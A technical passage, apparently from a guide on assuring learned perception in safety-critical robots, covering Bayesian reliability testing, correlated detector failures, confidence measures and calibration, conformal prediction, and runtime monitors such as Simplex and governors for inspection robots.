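The assessor needs little more than a quarter of the 3,000 trials in the ordinary calculation if the prior evidence is strong, but slightly more than 3,000 if it is weak. In the last row, the worst prior places all its probability right at the boundary of the claim, on both sides, where testing cannot separate good detectors from bad ones, so confidence stays at 90 percent however many trials are run.

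A single failure sharply reduces confidence. Suppose the assessor in the first row also believes that no such detector fails less than once in 100,000 verdicts. If the detector makes a mistake just after its 830th success, and the record shows only that it failed, confidence falls from 95 to about 17 percent. The detector then needs about 4,600 further successes to bring confidence back to 95 percent.

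More detailed records can lower confidence further. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. If the record shows that the failure was a missed obstacle, and the assessor has set a minimum only for the total failure rate, confidence drops to zero and no amount of later success restores it. This happens because the assessor's beliefs allow for a good detector whose only errors are false alarms, and one missed obstacle rules that detector out. Confidence can recover only if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of error. A less detailed log of the same events would have given higher confidence, so a site should record the type of every error.

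Salako and Muhammad wrote in 2025 that the method's conservatism depends on the statistical model, the claim and which beliefs the assessor can justify, so Adelard overstated it in 2021 when it recommended the method to ONR for its "absolute conservatism". Choosing the worst prior provides no protection if the trials are not independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), more testing can even reduce confidence when prior evidence is weak and the tests may be correlated. A slightly inadequate component might also produce a long run of successes if its successes come in streaks.

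Prior confidence is harder to justify for learned components than for conventional software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) found in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims, but that large savings in testing depend on a design that gives strong expectations of safety before road testing. For conventional software, code analysis and a well-run development process can provide such expectations. Adelard doubts that either provides as much support for a neural network, and its *Route Map* finds AI standards still too immature to be a solid basis for assessment. Adelard also considers failures on out-of-distribution inputs very hard to quantify. An assessor who claims 90 percent confidence in a network before testing should therefore expect to defend that figure at length, and the best evidence would probably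 be tests of the same network at a similar site.

### Redundant detectors and common causes

Under the staffing principle, a site with ten inspection robots might keep a spare. The spare keeps the inspection going when another robot breaks down, but it recognises obstacles no better than the others because it runs the same network. To improve recognition, designers need several detectors that make different mistakes.

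The 2021 report for ONR shows how large the benefit could be. If five independent detectors are each right 90 percent of the time, their majority is right 99.1 percent of the time. The majority is wrong only if three or more detectors are wrong at once, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or about 0.9 percent. The report adds that the site would need evidence of independence.

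Now suppose that all five detectors fail on the same 2 percent of inputs, such as pictures of an object absent from all the training data. Each detector is still wrong on 10 percent of inputs overall, so its error rate on the other 98 percent is about 8.2 percent. The majority is wrong on the shared 2 percent and on roughly another 0.5 percent of all inputs, about 2.5 percent in total.

| Number of detectors | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if 2 percent of inputs defeat all |
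|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 | 0.9 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 9 | 0.09 percent | 2.03 percent |

Adding four more detectors cuts the error by a factor of almost ten in the first case and barely changes it in the second. The error rate cannot fall below 2 percent, however many detectors the designers add.

A stricter voting rule, which stops the robot whenever any one of the five detectors reports an obstacle, does not help with the shared failures either. If each detector independently has a 10 percent chance of missing an obstacle, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. If 2 percent of obstacles cause all five to fail, the rate is at least one in 50. The rule also causes many unnecessary stops. If each detector independently reports an obstacle in 5 percent of empty corridors, the robot will stop in about 23 percent of them.

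Sensors are more likely to share some failures than others. Adelard expected rain to make several sensors less accurate, but not all in the same way, so comparing them would still expose many of the errors. An object missing from the training data is more dangerous because all the sensors may fail to identify it. Developers can try to make networks differ by changing the order of the training pictures or training each network on a different subset. Adelard considers the effect of such changes unpredictable, and every version needs its own tests. Small variations also do not remove errors in the requirements or the training data. A range sensor that measures distance without a neural network is a more convincing second detector for the inspection robot because it does not depend on pictures.

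Testers can measure how much the failures overlap by running all the detectors on the same inputs. If five detectors each miss 10 percent of obstacles independently, all five should miss the same obstacle about 0.1 times on average in 10,000 pictures containing obstacles. If the testers find 200 such cases, these are the shared 2 percent, and the testers can tell from those pictures what kind of additional sensor the robot needs. The check depends on the choice of pictures, because an object that nobody thought to include in training may also be missing from the test.

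## Choosing and calibrating a confidence measure

Testing measures a network's average error rate over its operating domain, but a robot needs a confidence estimate for the current image. Engineers can derive this estimate from the network's output scores, from disagreement between several networks, or from the distance between the image and the training data. These methods differ in how much computation and network access they need, and in which failures they miss.

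### The largest softmax probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores, *z*, into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the inspection robots' network chooses between "path clear", "obstacle" and "person", and gives a picture scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probability of "path clear" is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. The simplest confidence measure is this largest probability. It needs no extra computation because the network already calculates it, and it works even when the supplier keeps the network's internals secret.

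Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between the scores. A picture that scores −6, −9 and −10 has little support for any class, but it also gets 0.94. Yellow plastic sheeting could therefore produce a confident classification. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tests several measures, including the energy score, which keeps the information that softmax discards. The energy score is based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores, which is 4.07 for the first picture and −5.93 for the second.

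### Checking confidence against results

Nothing in ordinary training ensures that 94 percent of the outputs with confidence 0.94 are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts test outputs into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

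ECE = Σ (*n*ᵍ / *N*) × |share correct in group *g* − average confidence in group *g*|

If 900 of 1,000 outputs with confidence 0.95 are right, and 700 of 1,000 outputs with confidence 0.70 are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0. Each group contains half the outputs, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.025.

A low ECE does not make a measure useful. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* that a measure that always reports the average success rate is perfectly calibrated. In the example, it would report 0.80 for all 2,000 outputs and have an ECE of zero, but it could not distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

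The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and it has two parts:

Brier score = mean of (*c* − *a*)² + mean of *a*(1 − *a*)

Here *c* is the confidence and *a* is the share of outputs with that confidence that are right. The first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures how mixed right and wrong outputs are within each confidence group. The original measure scores 0.001 + 0.150 = 0.151, and the constant one scores 0 + 0.160 = 0.160. The original measure has the better (lower) Brier score because it separates good outputs from bad.

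Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a group. The inspection robots' network is wrong on 1 percent of "path clear" verdicts overall but on 8.6 percent of those over wet floors. If it reported a confidence of 0.99 for every "path clear" verdict, the ECE would be zero, but its confidence over wet floors would be 7.6 percentage points too high. Assessors should therefore compute the ECE separately for each condition that affects safety.

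Many comparisons of confidence measures leave out calibration and test only whether failures get lower confidence than successes. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, *T*, before applying softmax. With *T* = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the largest probability falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The engineer chooses the *T* that makes the correct answers most probable overall on a separate set of labelled pictures. This takes very little computing. Someone who has only the class probabilities can use their logarithms in place of the scores.

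Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits by a positive number. This improves the calibration of its confidence but leaves the classes in the same order, so a wrong prediction stays wrong. It does not help a monitor much either. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes the ranking of uncertainty scores as unchanged after scaling. This is exactly true with two classes, so any threshold on the old score has an equivalent on the new one, but with three or more classes some images can swap places in the ranking.

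Temperature scaling works best when conditions stay the same. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks are often overconfident and that temperature scaling corrects this on familiar data. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that such corrections fall short when the data changes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studied networks that interpret satellite images, fitting *T* on clean images left one network's ECE under cloud nearly unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before scaling. The clean images contained no information about cloud, so the fitted value could not correct for it. Similarly, a value of *T* fitted under normal lighting in the plant may be wrong when a lamp fails.

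### Noise in the data and ignorance of the model

Low confidence can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a picture too dark for anyone to tell whether the path is clear. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, such as when a picture shows something that its training data hardly covered. Training on more pictures of the right kind reduces epistemic uncertainty, but a dark picture requires better lighting or another picture. The distinction also affects when to request a supervisor's help, because the supervisor may be no better able to judge the same dark picture.

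Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the standard formula to separate the two:

total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' average predictions

The models in the formula are versions of the network that fit the training data about equally well. Suppose four such networks estimate the probability that a path is clear.

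| Picture | The four estimates | Average | Variance within networks | Variance between networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corridor | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Plastic sheeting | 0.98, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The average is the same for both pictures, so only the disagreement among the networks shows the model's ignorance. A single network cannot provide this measure, either through its output probabilities or by being trained to output its own variance. *LM-X* (2026) describes a robot controller that outputs its own variance and states that this output does not isolate the model's ignorance or certify safety on out-of-distribution inputs.

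A flow-matching robot controller starts from random noise and turns it into a movement in small steps. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the paths from noise to movement are almost straight when the next action is unambiguous, and bend when several actions are valid or the situation is unfamiliar. The curvature of a single path is therefore a sign of uncertainty that takes almost no extra computation to obtain, but it does not by itself identify the cause.

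### Several networks, or several runs of one

A deep ensemble estimates ignorance by measuring disagreement directly.

1. Engineers train several networks, often five, on the same data from different random starting points.
2. Each network processes the new picture.
3. Software averages the softmax probabilities and takes the largest average as the confidence.
4. Software also computes the variance between the networks for each class and adds these variances up as a measure of ignorance.

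An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the training, memory and computing of a single network. It also misses failures that all its members share. For example, if no training image showed plastic sheeting, all five may classify it as open space.

Monte Carlo dropout uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off when the network goes into use. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same picture through the network many times with different units switched off, and using the average and spread of the results. This needs only one trained network, but 20 runs take 20 times the computing of one. Lee and Har note that the method does not transfer directly to large pretrained models that were trained without dropout. It also shares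 the main weakness of ensembles, because every run uses weights learned from the same data.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares these methods on small photographs of ten kinds of object. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy fell from 93.6 percent on clean pictures to 57.8 percent on heavily corrupted ones, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.021 to 0.251. Deep ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration on both sets of pictures, though Monte Carlo dropout did better than a single network.

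When conditions have changed only slightly, agreement within an ensemble may be weak evidence that the answer is right. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025), a study outside robotics, found that the spread of a five-model ensemble had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual error under a strong change in the data, but only about 0.04 under moderate and mild changes. The five models had probably converged on nearly the same solution. Monte Carlo dropout performed better in the milder cases.

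### Distance from the training data

Inside a network, each picture becomes a list of numbers called features. A distance measure compares the features of a new picture with those of the training pictures. Engineers run the training pictures through the network once and record the average features, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new picture with features *z* is then the square root of

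*d*² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

Scaling by the covariance gives more weight to differences in features that normally vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and a new image differs from the average by 2 in each. Then *d*² = 4/4 + 4/0.25 = 17, and the feature with the smaller variance contributes 16. For classifiers, the usual method is to compute the distance to each class and take the smallest.

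The method adds little computing per picture, but the engineer needs access to the network's features. It also fails if the network maps unfamiliar pictures to the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse.

Guérin and colleagues raise the more basic objection that distance measures only how unfamiliar an input is, and a network can still handle an unfamiliar input correctly. When they brightened an image classifier's test pictures in three steps, its accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent. At the first step, a measure that rejected every brightened picture would have rejected about four correct outputs for each wrong one. A network can also misclassify a picture that closely resembles its training data, and distance would not reveal the error. Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it catches.

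Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, use a different distance formula. They applied it to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Their measure is

*u*(*z*) = 1 − **k**ᵀ (**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹ **k**

where **k** holds the similarity of the new input to each training example, **K** holds the similarities between the training examples, and λ is a small constant. Similarity is exp(−*r*²/2ℓ²), where *r* is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a chosen length. With a single training example and a negligible λ, *u* is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. It approaches 1 far from all training data. The formula uses no correct answers and needs no further training.

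### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a score from any of these methods into a set of answers with a known error rate. Suppose the site accepts a 5 percent error rate and has 999 labelled pictures not used in training.

1. For each picture, compute *s* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer.
2. Sort the 999 values from smallest to largest.
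3. Take the value in position (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950, rounding up if the result is not a whole number. Call this value *q*.
4. For a new picture, put every answer with 1 − *p* ≤ *q* into the set.

If *q* is 0.80, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. A picture with probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 gets a set with one answer, and a picture with 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 gets a set with two. Building these sets takes very little extra computing.

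The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a probability of at least 95 percent if the new picture comes from the same source as the other 999. In that case, its value of *s* is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions when all are sorted together, so it has at least a 950 in 1,000 chance of being no larger than *q*. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the network, but a poor network will produce larger sets.

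This guarantee is an average over inputs. If 5 percent of pictures show wet floors, the sets could contain the right answer for 97 percent of dry-floor pictures but only 57 percent of wet-floor ones and still reach 95 percent overall. It is also an average over large and small sets. A robot would act without asking when a set has only one answer. If half of all sets are like this and every error falls among them, 10 percent of those single answers are wrong.

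The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, because the new picture then comes from a different source than the calibration pictures. If a leaking roof raises the share of wet floors to 20 percent, the overall figure in the example drops from 95 to 89 percent, although the network and *q* are unchanged. A site can reduce the problem by calibrating wet and dry floors separately if it has enough pictures of each.

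The error target also has to suit the task. The inspection robots' "path clear" verdicts are already wrong only 1 percent of the time, so a 5 percent target would be too loose. The strictest target possible with 999 pictures is 0.1 percent. At that target, *q* is the largest of the 999 values, so a single mislabelled picture could make the sets useless.

Ordinary conformal scores treat harmless and dangerous situations alike. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) addresses this with a score that adapts to features of the situation. The method runs on a mobile robot's onboard computer, which draws less than 30 watts.

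### Robots that ask for help

KnowNo (Ren et al., 2023) used conformal sets to decide when a robot should ask a question. A language model rated several possible plans for an instruction. If the conformal set contained one plan, the robot carried it out, and if it contained several, the robot asked a person to choose. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) objects that KnowNo assumed the robot could carry out any plan it chose.

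Their own system also checks whether the robot can do the task. The robot's controller proposes ten movements, and a second model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, describes these outcomes in words and rates them against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". The conformal set determines what happens next.

| Contents of the set | What the robot does |
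|---|---|
| One movement | Carries it out |
| Several options | Asks the person a question in words |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks the person to correct its movements |

A task involves several such decisions, which are not independent because each one affects the next picture. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one calibration case and use its worst score. They calibrated with 80 cases for a target of 85 percent and tested on 40.

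The best version reached the target in simulation and in two tasks with a real robot arm. When the task was to place a cup in one of two bins, people had to intervene in 6 percent of the steps with this version, compared with 10 percent when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16 percent when disagreement within an ensemble triggered the request for help. Ensemble disagreement caused more requests partly because there are several good ways to grasp a cup, so different movements do not always indicate a problem.

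How often the robot asks questions depends on the confidence score. When Yuan and colleagues had the vision-language model reason step by step before rating the options, the robot asked questions in nearly every case. Conformal prediction can keep the error rate on target with such a score, but only by producing prediction sets too large to be useful. The experiment is also a weak check on the coverage guarantee, because with 40 test cases the measured coverage has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

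*CPNav* (November 2026) extends the approach to robots searching for an object in unfamiliar buildings. It uses conformal sets to govern each navigation action, whereas earlier work on this task used uncertainty mainly to decide when to stop exploring.

A request for help is useful only if the helper does better than the robot. Keller and colleagues tested this by passing uncertain cases to a second, stronger controller, which stood in for a person. When the camera on the robot's wrist went black, the stronger controller succeeded in 50 percent of attempts and the original in none. But when something hid most of the target object, it did 9 percentage points worse than the original.

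### Confidence in vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model makes many small decisions before anyone can tell whether the task has succeeded. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tests whether the probabilities a model assigns to its first action predict success at the whole task, using 22 combinations of models and simulated household tasks with 500 attempts for each.

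The ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381 across models and tasks. The highest value came from OpenVLA, which succeeded in 53 percent of attempts at a set of long tasks, and most of that error came from overconfidence. UniVLA succeeded in 97 percent of attempts at a different set but still had an ECE of 0.162. Its error must come mainly from underconfidence, because a model with that success rate can be overconfident by at most 3 percentage points on average. A correction that only lowers confidence would therefore improve OpenVLA's calibration but worsen UniVLA's.

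Averaging confidence over 20 rewordings of the same instruction reduced OpenVLA's expected calibration error on one set of tasks from 0.088 to 0.053. Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or worsened. Late in a failed attempt, the model may still give its next action a high probability even if, for example, a bottle has already fallen over.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues argue that action probabilities need not follow task success. If the people who demonstrated a task opened and closed the empty gripper at random, the model will be unsure what to do with the gripper even when the choice doesn't affect the task. They therefore trained a separate predictor on attempts labelled as successes or failures, partly by moving its estimate at each step towards its estimate at the next. With this training, action probabilities became competitive with measures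 that use the model's internal features, although earlier work had judged them insufficient. The probabilities apparently contain useful information, but extracting it requires records of real failures.

### Comparisons on changed robot tasks

Lee and Har compared five confidence measures on a vision-language-action model in scenes that differed from its training. In simulation, they moved objects, altered the surroundings or changed the objects' appearance, for a total of 12 sets of tasks and 6,000 attempts. They then trained a real robot arm to pick up a green cup and tested it 50 times with a black one. All figures are AUROC.

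| Measure | Average in simulation | Lowest and highest of the 12 sets | Real arm, black cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest cluster of familiar features | 0.625 | 0.362 to 0.948 | 0.822 |
| Prediction error of a small network trained on familiar features | 0.736 | 0.542 to 0.968 | 0.948 |
| Variance of repeated samples from one model | 0.814 | 0.484 to 0.948 | 0.803 |
| Entropy (spread) of sampled gripper positions | 0.843 | 0.428 to 0.951 | 0.716 |
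| Disagreement between slightly altered copies of the model | 0.866 | 0.640 to 0.961 | 0.862 |

The last measure is Lee and Har's own. It imitates an ensemble by adding small random changes to the model's weights, which avoids training more models but still requires running the model several times. It performed best on average in simulation, but on the real arm it performed worse than the second measure, which detects unfamiliar features. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity was a better sign of failure when the robot had only one simple task.

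The range within each row is wider than the differences between the averages. On one set of tasks with moved objects, three of the five measures did worse than guessing and the best scored only 0.640. Averages over published tests are therefore a poor guide to choosing a measure for a particular site. Lee and Har also used conformal prediction to cap false alarms during successful attempts at 5 percent, but they state that the guarantee holds only under familiar conditions.

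Keller and colleagues found distance measures more competitive. They made 17 kinds of change to the starting scene, instruction or robot state, and measured how well each method distinguished changed inputs from unchanged ones. The better of their two distance measures had an average AUROC of 0.86 and the faster one 0.81, compared with 0.80 for disagreement between two separately trained models. The faster measure scored 500 starting situations in 0.8 minutes on a graphics processor, while the pair of models took 38.8 minutes.

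The measure that needed less computation did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50) at detecting a 3-centimetre error in the robot's reported hand position, though a separate distance computed only on the robot's own state detected the error perfectly. Keller and colleagues also confirmed that an input's unfamiliarity does not reliably indicate how much it will harm performance. Mild image noise raised the distance without reducing the success rate, while some scene changes that were harder to detect reduced the success rate by about 40 percentage points. These results come from one model in simulation, and detecting a change is easier than predicting failure, the task Lee and Har measured.

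### A rule of choice

An engineer can begin with the access and computing available, then check whether the resulting measure can detect the failure the site fears most.

| Access and computing | Measure to use | Failure it suits | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities only, one run per picture | Largest softmax probability with temperature scaling | Ambiguous pictures in familiar conditions | Unfamiliar pictures with confident scores |
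| Internal features, one run per picture | Distance from the training data | New objects, faulty cameras, changed surroundings | Errors on familiar-looking pictures |
| A network trained with dropout, many runs per picture | Monte Carlo dropout | Thinly covered conditions, when a second network is too expensive | Errors common to all the runs |
| The training data, and computing for several networks | Deep ensemble | Thinly covered conditions, especially after a large change | Errors that all the networks share |

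Conformal prediction can be added to any row if the robot can wait for an answer and the site has labelled pictures from current conditions. Combining rows is often sensible, since softmax and distance respond to different failures and together need only one run of the network. Object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, have fewer options. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that researchers have designed most measures of unfamiliarity for classifiers and very few for detectors.

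Computing time matters more for fast machines than for slow ones. If one model takes 20 milliseconds to run, an ensemble of five run in sequence takes 100 milliseconds. In that time, a robotaxi travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 1.4 metres, but a slow inspection robot hardly moves. The inspection robots could therefore use an ensemble for dim corridors and a distance measure for plastic sheeting. Neither would reliably catch a reflection on a wet floor that looks like an ordinary dry corridor, so the site would do better to buy a range sensor for that failure.

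## Building a monitor that acts on a suspected failure

A confidence measure affects a robot's behaviour only when a monitor compares it with a limit and triggers a response. A monitor can also use other signals. The signal it uses largely determines which failures it can catch, and whether catching them helps depends on the response.

### What a monitor can check

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the threat they address: conditions outside the operating domain, inputs unlike the training data, and errors by the network itself. They put plausibility checks on outputs in the last group, but these checks have their own row below because many work without access to the network. The examples are illustrative.

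| What the monitor checks | In the disused plant | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whether conditions lie in the operating domain | A light meter stops the robot when a corridor is too dark | Errors under permitted conditions |
| Whether the input resembles the training data | Software flags a picture darker than almost all the training pictures | Errors on ordinary-looking pictures |
| Whether the output is plausible or agrees with another sensor | Software flags "path clear" when a range sensor reports an object ahead | Hazards that neither sensor can detect |
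| Whether the component is likely to be wrong on this input | Software flags "path clear" when confidence is below a threshold | Confident errors |

Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each of their three groups, to protect a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The domain monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was within a defined approach cone, for example no more than 3 nautical miles out. The input monitor measured each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected the picture if any of these was extreme compared with the training pictures. The third monitor checked the network itself, and rejected a detection if the network's internal values fell outside the range recorded for correct detections. The domain and input monitors ran first because they can reject a picture before the network processes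 it.

The written domain also required clear daylight and no fog, but the data contained no weather records, so the domain monitor could not check either condition. A site should compare its domain definition with its list of sensors, because the monitor cannot enforce a condition that no sensor measures. The same check is worth running on the training data. In the runway dataset, about 36 percent of the 12,212 training pictures were outside the domain.

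Adelard's 2021 report for ONR gives an example of a cross-check between sensors, which is to compare a distance measured by lidar, which uses laser pulses, with one from a stereo camera. It also describes a more ambitious monitor that keeps a model of the surroundings and predicts what each sensor should report next. The pattern of disagreement between predictions and readings helps to choose a response as well as to detect a problem. If one sensor differs from its prediction, that sensor is probably faulty. If all the front-facing cameras keep differing from theirs, the sun may be dazzling them. If most of the sensors disagree with the model, something in the world has probably moved, and the model needs updating.

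A monitor can also estimate the probability that a system will break a safety rule within a set number of steps, and raise an alarm when that probability exceeds a limit. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) build such a monitor in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. They learn a model of the system from simulated runs and give each probability in it as a range. If the chance that a person steps into a robot's path in the next second lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the monitor uses whichever value gives the highest risk, here 0.3. Its risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same sensors, provided that the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges.

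### Simplex and the governor

The best-known way to connect a monitor to a machine is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha published in 2001. It has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify
- a simple controller that engineers can verify
- a switch that hands control to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe region.

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover. In the inspection robot, the complex controller would be the neural network and its route planner, and the simple one would only apply the brakes. The safety case then depends mainly on the brakes, the switch and the sensor that supplies the switch's input.

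The "governor" that RAIN wants between a learned classifier and the motors needs no second controller, since it can simply pass, limit or block each command. RAIN's white paper, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, asks developers to write down beforehand what the machine must never do, and to enforce those limits with run-time monitors that they have proved correct. Operators should understand the limits too, so that they can recognise when the machine has exceeded them. A governor for the inspection robot might enforce four rules:

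- Forward speed never exceeds 1 metre per second.
- The robot brakes if the range sensor reports an object within 1.2 metres.
- The robot does not move on sensor data more than 0.2 seconds old.
- After a flag, the robot does not move until a supervisor consents.

Engineers can verify these rules because none of them involves interpreting an image. For the same reason, the governor cannot check whether "path clear" is correct, and only limits the harm when that output is wrong.

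Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that applies Sha's idea to obstacle detection in cars. Its safety layer finds obstacles in lidar data with a geometric algorithm instead of a neural network. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If *k* were 0.02 and *b* were 5 centimetres, an obstacle 10 centimetres high would be certain to show up within 2.5 metres. This also sets a maximum safe speed, because the vehicle must be able to stop within that distance. If the learned component misses an obstacle that the safety layer has found, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop.

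### When a monitor may use learned outputs

Perception Simplex brakes too often because it does not distinguish between lanes. The learned component detects lanes, but Bansal and colleagues note that safety standards for cars and aircraft software keep unverifiable information out of the safety layer. Their Synergistic Simplex lets some information pass in both directions between the learned component and the safety layer.

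In one approach, the safety layer sends the violated constraint back to the learned component, which generates a new plan. If the new plan passes the same check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car brakes. This adds little risk because the safety layer checks every plan before the car follows it.

Passing information in the other direction, from the learned component to the safety layer, requires more care. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph whose arrows show which functions depend on which. Whether the safety layer may use a function's output depends on that function's position in the graph relative to the learned obstacle detector.

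| Position of the function | May the safety layer use its output? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: no chain of arrows connects it to the detector in either direction | Yes | A fault in the detector cannot reach the safety layer through it |
| Upstream: the detector depends on it | No | One fault could mislead both the detector and the safety layer |
| Downstream: it depends on the detector | No | The link would create a loop, which the proof does not cover |

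The graph must contain no loops, and every chain of arrows must end at the same function, such as the planner. For the car, the guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away.

Lane detection qualifies as independent. While it works, a failure of the obstacle detector alone cannot cause a collision, as in Perception Simplex. The designs differ when both detectors fail. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane-detection fault makes the car's plan unsafe, *f*₂ the chance that an obstacle-detection fault does so, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane-detection fault misleads the safety layer. The last column uses invented values for these of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, in order.

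| Design | Chance of an unsafe plan when both detectors fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.9 |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.5 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.7 |

Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk because neither design's guarantee covers a double failure, and a car that cannot find its lane is in danger anyway. Their argument is reasonable if double failures are rare. But they call two functions independent when neither output depends on the other, so the functions may still share a camera or a network. In their driving tests, a single end-to-end network supplied both the lanes and the obstacles. An assessor should therefore measure how often both functions fail on the same images before accepting the argument.

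The tests used a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and situation. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected car always hit it, and both protected cars always stopped in time. When the obstacle was close by in the next lane, Perception Simplex completed the route in one of ten runs, and the version with lane information did so in seven. In a separate simulator, sending constraints back to the planner let the car finish 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping permanently. The driving tests had no other traffic, so they could not show how a sudden stop would affect a car behind.

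### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Simplex needs a rule that separates safe from unsafe states. Such a rule may be hard to write for a robot arm putting a cup in a bin, and a failure can develop over many small movements. Researchers have therefore built detectors that learn what a normal attempt looks like. Most of them monitor a policy, the learned component that chooses the robot's movements. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements at a time, called an action chunk.

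FAIL-Detect, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), turns the policy's inputs and outputs into a single score at each step and flags the attempt when the score becomes unusual. It learns only from successful attempts. FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), combines two signals, which *FailBench* (2026) describes as unfamiliarity in the policy's internal features and entropy, or spread, in its action chunks. Sentinel, presented in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether successive action chunks agree. It also uses a vision-language model to answer questions about progress from the video, which can catch a robot that is consistently doing the wrong thing. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the planned movements, measuring their size and their consistency over time.

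Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate how much of the task remains. They take successful demonstrations, label each moment with the fraction of time left, and fit a linear function that predicts this fraction from the policy's internal values. At run time, the score is

*s* = predicted fraction left − (1 − *t*/*μ*)

where *t* is the elapsed time and *μ* the average length of a successful attempt. If a task usually takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10 seconds. A predicted fraction of 0.8 gives a score of 0.3, meaning that the robot is well behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold.

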